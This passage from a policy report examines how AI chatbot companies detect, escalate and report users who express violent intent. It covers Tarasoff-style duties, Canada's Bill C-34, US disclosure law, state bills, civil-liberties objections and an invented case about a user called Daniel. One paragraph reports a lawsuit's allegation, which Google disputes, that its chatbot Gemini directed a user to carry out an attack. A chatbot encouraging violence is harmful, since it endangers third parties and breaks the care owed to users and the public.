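|---|---|---|
| No referral, followed by an attack | Police investigations, lawsuits and the press | Tumbler Ridge |
| A referral, followed by an arrest | Arrest reports and police interviews | The Florida woman and the Brazilian farmer |
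| A referral that police quickly close | It rarely does | None described here |
| No referral and no known attack | A leak from the company | The Texas pupil |
| An intervention that stops a planned attack without an arrest | It rarely does, because the files are confidential | A few cases that assessors have described anonymously |

The fourth row must contain almost every user whom monitors have ever flagged, but its only example is one pupil. Outsiders could learn from the third row how often the police visit somebody harmless if such visits were made public. But neither the company nor the police has much reason to announce them, and the person visited may prefer that nobody finds out.

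Cases in the last row are nearly as hard to observe. One threat assessor told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases in which people had used chatbots while showing signs of violent intent. Most involved a risk of workplace violence, and interventions stopped all of the cases before anyone was hurt. The assessor cannot publish the files, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these people would have attacked. The chats came to light during the investigations, so these cases do not show that an AI company's monitors would have found the chats first.

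The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a banned user can return unnoticed and that staff can correctly sense danger in an account their company decides not to report. One case cannot show how often staff are wrong when they sense danger. To measure that, researchers would need to trace banned users as Warren and colleagues traced people convicted of threats to kill. They would take everyone OpenAI banned for violent content in a given month, including the users nobody thought of referring, and look for them in police records over the following years. Some accounts would have no real name attached, and privacy law might prevent the matching in some countries. Even an incomplete study would include the harmless users whom news reports leave out.

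## Proposed rules for answering, escalating and reporting

OpenAI's leaders followed the company's own rules in deciding what to do about the Tumbler Ridge account. Lawyers, legislators and prosecutors have since proposed rules that would bind AI companies. Several of these proposals build on the older legal question of what a therapist must do when a patient talks about killing someone.

### The Tarasoff rulings

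A patient at a University of California hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the patient's doctors thought he needed to be confined and told the campus police. The officers found him rational and let him go after making him promise to stay away from her, and he later killed her.

Her parents sued because nobody had warned the family. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect. If a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. In California, therapists now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

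Lior counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect and another 17 that allow them to do so. The other four recognise no such duty.

The doctors in the Tarasoff case did tell the police, so a rule that required only a police report would not have changed what happened. Tarasoff herself needed to be warned. An AI company would often find it hard to warn the person at risk, because a user may write only "my ex" or "my boss" without giving a name.

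### Whether AI companies should have a similar duty

The argument for a duty depends on what the company knows and could do. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the law may require people to act if they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can at least warn somebody. Lior thinks the duty could be easier to apply to an AI company than to a therapist, who must break professional confidentiality to give a warning.

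OpenAI's chief executive has compared conversations with AI to legally protected conversations with therapists. UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports law professor Ryan Calo's reply that this protection would not necessarily apply when harm is pending. A company that wanted the confidentiality therapists have would find it hard to argue that it shouldn't also have their duty when harm is pending.

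The duty would also let courts consider the familiar questions of what the company's staff knew and whether they acted reasonably, without first settling whether a chatbot is a defective product. Lior's example is a lawsuit against Google by a father whose son killed himself. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. According to The New Republic, he also alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent his son to Miami airport to carry out an attack, which failed only because the truck his son was waiting for did not appear. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play.

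On the other side, Lior points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a reviewer at an AI company has never met the user. Many users who talk about violence name no victim. A large AI company also has hundreds of millions of users, so an error rate that would be tolerable in a clinic could produce a huge number of mistaken reports. A company that is liable for what it knows might also stop looking for threats, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance.

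Under the words "should have determined", a jury could read one user's messages after a massacre without seeing the many similar messages that led to no violence. A duty that applied only once staff had read a conversation and judged the user dangerous would reduce this problem. Lior also favours starting narrowly, with conversations that automated systems have already flagged.

A narrow duty might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI's staff disagreed about it. But if the law also required companies to record their reasons, a court could examine who overruled the worried reviewers and why.

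### The New York University framework

The New York University Center on Tech Policy proposes regulating how companies make these decisions. Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises its framework, whose title refers to the American crisis line and the emergency number. The framework separates three responses:

- **Police referral.** A person reviews the case first, and the company refers only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence.
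- **Company intervention.** The company uses its own discretion when a conversation is concerning but not clearly illegal.
- **Crisis support.** The 988 line is a possible source of help when signs of violence are linked to a personal crisis.

The messages that the Florida woman allegedly sent to Claude would probably meet the test for a police referral. Judging by OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge conversations would have been left to the company's discretion. The test is stricter than OpenAI's current one, which does not require a user to spell out the target, means and timing.

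Companies would have to publish a violence escalation policy and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor users. They would be accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith. This is fairer than judging them by outcomes alone, because even careful reviewers will sometimes dismiss a person who later attacks.

A company could write an undemanding policy and follow it perfectly. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every policy to specify details such as how quickly a person must read an urgent flag, who decides when reviewers disagree, and when someone rechecks a closed case.

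### Canada's Bill C-34

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged Canadian ministers to include chatbots in a planned law on online harms. On 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers chatbots and social media and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

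The bill does not require AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. British Columbia had asked for such a duty, and its attorney general criticised the omission, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Section 58 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a company to tell the regulator what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Accredited researchers could apply for access to some of the underlying data. These rules would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's published figures, but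 they would not require companies to report how many referrals turned out to concern harmless people.

Under Section 51, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

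This would help some people, but it responds only to users who make a threat, so it would miss someone who calmly asks about a former partner's movements. The section also leaves open what happens after the interruption. A chatbot could give a crisis line's details and keep talking, or it could end the chat and lose the chance to learn more.

Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the maximum fine at C$20 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The government has not yet decided how many users a service must have before the law applies to it. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The minister said he was open to changes. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the Commons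 and then the Senate, and the regulator would have to be set up and consult on detailed regulations.

### US disclosure law and the risk of state searches

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing their contents. But a company may disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

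The exception permits a report but does not require one. It also applies more clearly to a user who threatens to shoot someone tonight than to one who may be in the early stages of planning. A company could therefore find it harder to justify referring people early, when a threat assessor would have the most time to help. Congress wrote the act decades before chatbots, and its categories fit them awkwardly because a user writing to a chatbot is not messaging another person.

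A law that forced companies to scan every conversation would raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but generally not from searches by private companies. However, courts may treat a company as an agent of the state if the government compels it to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal regulations, although it found the tests reasonable.

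If a court treated compelled scanning as an unreasonable search, prosecutors might be unable to use what the company found. Federal law reduces this risk by requiring companies to report child abuse images they discover without requiring them to look for any. The New York University framework has the same advantage because it imposes no general duty to monitor.

Canada has a similar protection in section 8 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than is reasonably necessary. Having a chatbot interrupt a conversation to suggest a crisis line gives the state no information about the user, so it should be easier to defend than compulsory reporting.

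### State bills and the prosecutors' appeal

Nearly a dozen US states require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and direct users to help, according to Hanson. None of these laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Hanson also warns that, to comply, a company may have to infer facts about a user's mental health, while privacy laws in states such as Washington restrict what it can do with that information.

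A California bill extends the idea to violence against others. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers the version before the committee in April. Under it, a companion chatbot must warn a user who credibly expresses an intent or desire to harm somebody, and refer them to 988. If the user does so again within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop replying until a human moderator has read the messages in context and recorded the reasons for what happens next. The company must judge the user's words in context, not by keywords alone, and may not describe the pause as a punishment.

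Requiring written reasons is valuable. The 72-hour limit is less convincing, because it would catch someone who has one terrible weekend but could miss someone whose plans develop over two months. The pause could also leave a person in crisis with no reply if reviewers have a backlog.

Florida's attorney general wants more severe penalties. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. Heavy liability could make companies more careful but also more defensive. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies that fear lawsuits over suicide will push hotline numbers at everyone or cut conversations short. Similar pressure over violence could lead them to report every case they cannot rule out to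 the police.

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They ask the companies to publish their firearm safety policies in one place and audit them throughout the service's life. The letters have no legal force. The prosecutors have asked to meet the companies.

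The prosecutors also want a "crisis protocol" for users who show both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. Users could not switch it off by calling the conversation role-play. Would-be attackers and honest novelists would both say that they were writing fiction, so the claim is weak evidence. But a human reviewer should be able to lift the protocol so that novelists don't get stuck in it. A rule limited to firearms would also miss plans to attack with a knife, as in Southport.

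### The civil-liberties case

In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that a company cannot find the few dangerous conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. Users might then avoid talking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. Companies facing vague duties and large fines might also send false alarms to the police, who would see private messages without first having to persuade a judge.

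Neilson overstates what the bill requires. Section 51 would have the chatbot direct the user to a crisis service, but he reads it as a duty to refer conversations to such services, possibly including the police. Section 58 would penalise a company for hiding its criteria, not for referring too few people. His concern about incentives is stronger, since a company that must publish its number of referrals may not want to report a low number after an attack.

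An unexpected police visit can lead to a forced hospital stay, violence if officers arrive expecting a gunman, or weeks in custody without charge, as in the Brazilian case. People who have a mental illness or good reason to fear the police may suffer most from a mistake.

Reporting could also reduce safety if it stops people from confiding. Suppose 100 people planning attacks would tell a chatbot, and the chatbot would talk five of them out of it. Now suppose a reporting rule prevents another ten attacks for every 100 such people who still confide. If 80 still confide, the chatbot and the police together prevent 12 attacks. If only 30 do, they prevent an average of 4.5, slightly fewer than the five prevented without reporting. These figures are invented, and neither Neilson nor supporters of reporting have measured how many people would stop confiding. The calculation also leaves out everyone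 who was never going to attack but would lose somewhere to talk about frightening thoughts.

### The case made by victims and assessors

A privacy rule should consider the interests of the person in danger as well as the user's, because that person usually doesn't know the conversation exists. A woman whose former husband writes about killing her cannot respond by changing her locks, staying with a friend or asking a court for protection unless someone tells her. None of these steps requires proof that he would have attacked, and many would do him no harm.

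Families also object to companies setting the rules for whether other people are warned. The New Republic points out that OpenAI decides for itself what "imminent and credible" means and that the public knows little about how it chose the definition. It suggests that police and civil society groups could audit such rules. In November, a paediatrician urged Canadian MPs to pass Bill C-34 quickly, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital safety bill* (2026). A supporter of the bill told the committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed", MediaPolicy.ca reports.

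Threat assessors add that waiting until danger is imminent wastes the time in which gentle measures could work. Months before an attack, a relative may be able to take away a gun, or a doctor to treat the person's depression. On the day of the attack, the police may have little choice but to use force.

Civil-liberties groups often fear that a referral will bring armed officers to the door, while assessors hope it will lead to a quiet inquiry by trained staff. Either can happen, depending on where the referral goes. A country with good local threat assessment units could therefore justify referring people at a lower level of risk than one where the only option is an emergency call. Building those units would do more to reconcile the two sides than adjusting the word "imminent" again.

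### Responses that do not involve the police

A company can take several steps before it considers a referral. These steps do much less harm to an innocent person than a referral would, so a threshold based on the harm of errors is far lower for them.

The AI can ask what the user means. A question such as "Are you thinking of hurting her?" lets someone who was exaggerating say so, and lets someone who is undecided talk about it. The user may lie in reply. The company should tell users that staff may read their answers, because otherwise it would be using a caring-sounding question to interrogate them secretly.

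An AI that declines to give practical help can still respond to the person's mixed feelings, as the assessor who spoke to Mother Jones recommended, and encourage them to put distance between themselves and any weapon.

A crisis line connects the user with a person. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that matches users with a nearby service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to help users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder.

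In April 2026, ThroughLine was also testing a service for people who show signs of violent extremism, but had not set a release date. The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, had not decided whether it would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher, told Reuters that its success might depend on the quality of the follow-up and of the services people reach. Staff at a suicide helpline may not know how to respond to a caller who wants to kill his manager.

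Taylor warned that if a chatbot shuts down after someone discloses a crisis, nobody else knows and the person may still have no support. Reuters also cites a 2025 New York University study that found heavier moderation had led sympathisers of militant groups to move to less regulated services such as Telegram.

A trusted contact is a friend or relative the user has named in advance. Lior suggests that even adults may need to name one before they use a chatbot. A sister, for example, can call, visit and find out whether there is a gun in the house. The company would have to check that the contact is not the person the user is angry with. A user who is hiding a plan could also name nobody or give a false number.

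### One conversation, three methods

An invented user, Daniel, has lost his job at a warehouse and blames his manager, Ruth. Over five weeks he writes to a chatbot on most days, usually about ordinary things. Five moments matter:

| Day | What Daniel writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | He asks for help with an appeal against his dismissal and says Ruth lied about him |
| 9 | He says he could kill her, then asks for a soup recipe |
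| 20 | He says his wife has left and he has stopped looking for work. He has now written about Ruth on eleven different days |
| 27 | He politely asks how he could find out which days Ruth is at work |
| 33 | His appeal has failed. He says he has tried everything and that after Thursday it won't matter |

If the system judges each message alone, a monitor flags the day 9 message because of the threat, but a reviewer sees a common expression of anger followed by a request for soup and dismisses it. The question on day 27 looks like one any former colleague might ask, so the chatbot answers it. On day 33 the chatbot may recognise a risk of suicide and give Daniel the number of a crisis line, but nothing connects the message with Ruth.

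Suppose a keyword checklist gives one point for each violent term and sends a conversation to a reviewer at three points. Daniel scores one point in five weeks, for "kill". A crime novelist could score three in a paragraph. Lowering the threshold to one would send Daniel's conversation to a reviewer on day 9, along with those of everyone else who used the word that day, and would still not identify day 27 or day 33 as worse.

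**Using structured professional judgment.** The reviewer rates a fixed list of factors and uses "don't know" where the chats give no answer. These are the ratings before the model asks Daniel anything on day 33:

| Factor | Day 9 | Day 27 | Day 33 | Who could find out more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Present | Present | Present | His former employer |
| Recent losses | Partly present | Present | Present | His wife |
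| Fixation on Ruth | Don't know | Partly present | Present | His wife or brother |
| Planning or preparation | Don't know | Partly present | Partly present | Police or former colleagues |
| Last resort behaviour | Don't know | Don't know | Present | His brother |
| Access to weapons | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know | Police or his brother |
| Earlier violence | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know | Police |
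| Alarm among people who know him | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know | His wife or former colleagues |

Nobody would fill in the day 9 column at the time, because no human needs to read the chats that early. The reviewer adds it later from the history.

On day 1 the model helps with the appeal. On day 9 it says he sounds furious and asks whether he means it. Daniel says he doesn't, and the model gives him the recipe. On day 20 it asks how he is sleeping and who he can talk to, and suggests a support service. An automated monitor notes the losses and the growing preoccupation with Ruth, but both are true of many unhappy people who have lost a job.

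Day 27 is different because Daniel now wants to know where Ruth will be. The model tells him it won't help with that and asks what he hopes would happen if he saw her. He says he wants her to listen. The model offers to help him put his complaint in writing. The monitor sends the case to a human reviewer, who reads the relevant history that day.

The reviewer writes a short formulation. Daniel has lost his job and his marriage, blames one person for both and is counting on the appeal. If it fails, he might go to the warehouse to argue and then hit Ruth in anger, go there armed, or harm only himself. He might equally want to hand her a letter. The reviewer puts the level of concern at medium, asks a threat assessor for a second opinion and decides against a referral for now. Another assessor could reasonably want to ask the police what they know. The case comes up for review after seven days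 or when Daniel hears about his appeal, whichever is sooner.

The news comes on day 33, a Monday, so the review happens a day early. The model asks Daniel whether he is thinking of killing himself or hurting Ruth, and what is happening on Thursday.

Suppose he answers that he is sick of thinking about her and is moving in with his brother, 200 miles away, on Thursday. The answer offers an innocent explanation for the most alarming phrase. The reviewer lowers the level of concern, makes no referral and looks at the case again on Friday to see whether he has moved.

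Now suppose Daniel answers that he doesn't know, that he got his old hunting rifle back from his brother, and that part of him hopes somebody will stop him. A reviewer reads this immediately and calls the police. The referral gives them Daniel's words, Ruth's workplace, the deadline and the brother's role, and lists what the company doesn't know. It includes his hope of being stopped, because officers who know he is undecided may approach him differently. The police can warn Ruth and ask the brother about the rifle.

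Meanwhile the model keeps talking to Daniel. It tells him that the part of him that wants to be stopped matters, urges him to ring his brother now and get the rifle out of the house, and gives him a crisis line number. It does not promise that the conversation is private or claim to have called anyone itself.

Structured judgment does better here partly because the example contains the clues this method uses. Among a thousand real users with Daniel's record on day 27, perhaps none would attack anyone. The method also requires the company to keep and connect five weeks of private conversation, some of it about the end of a marriage, and to do the same for many people who only wanted help with an appeal. A company could limit the intrusion by letting staff see the history only after a flag like the one on day 27, and by deleting the assessment once the case has been closed for a fixed period.

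The morning after the referral, the reviewer checks that the right police force has received it, then looks at the case again on Friday. If officers have visited Daniel, found no rifle and closed their file, the reviewer still needs to know whether they spoke to his brother.
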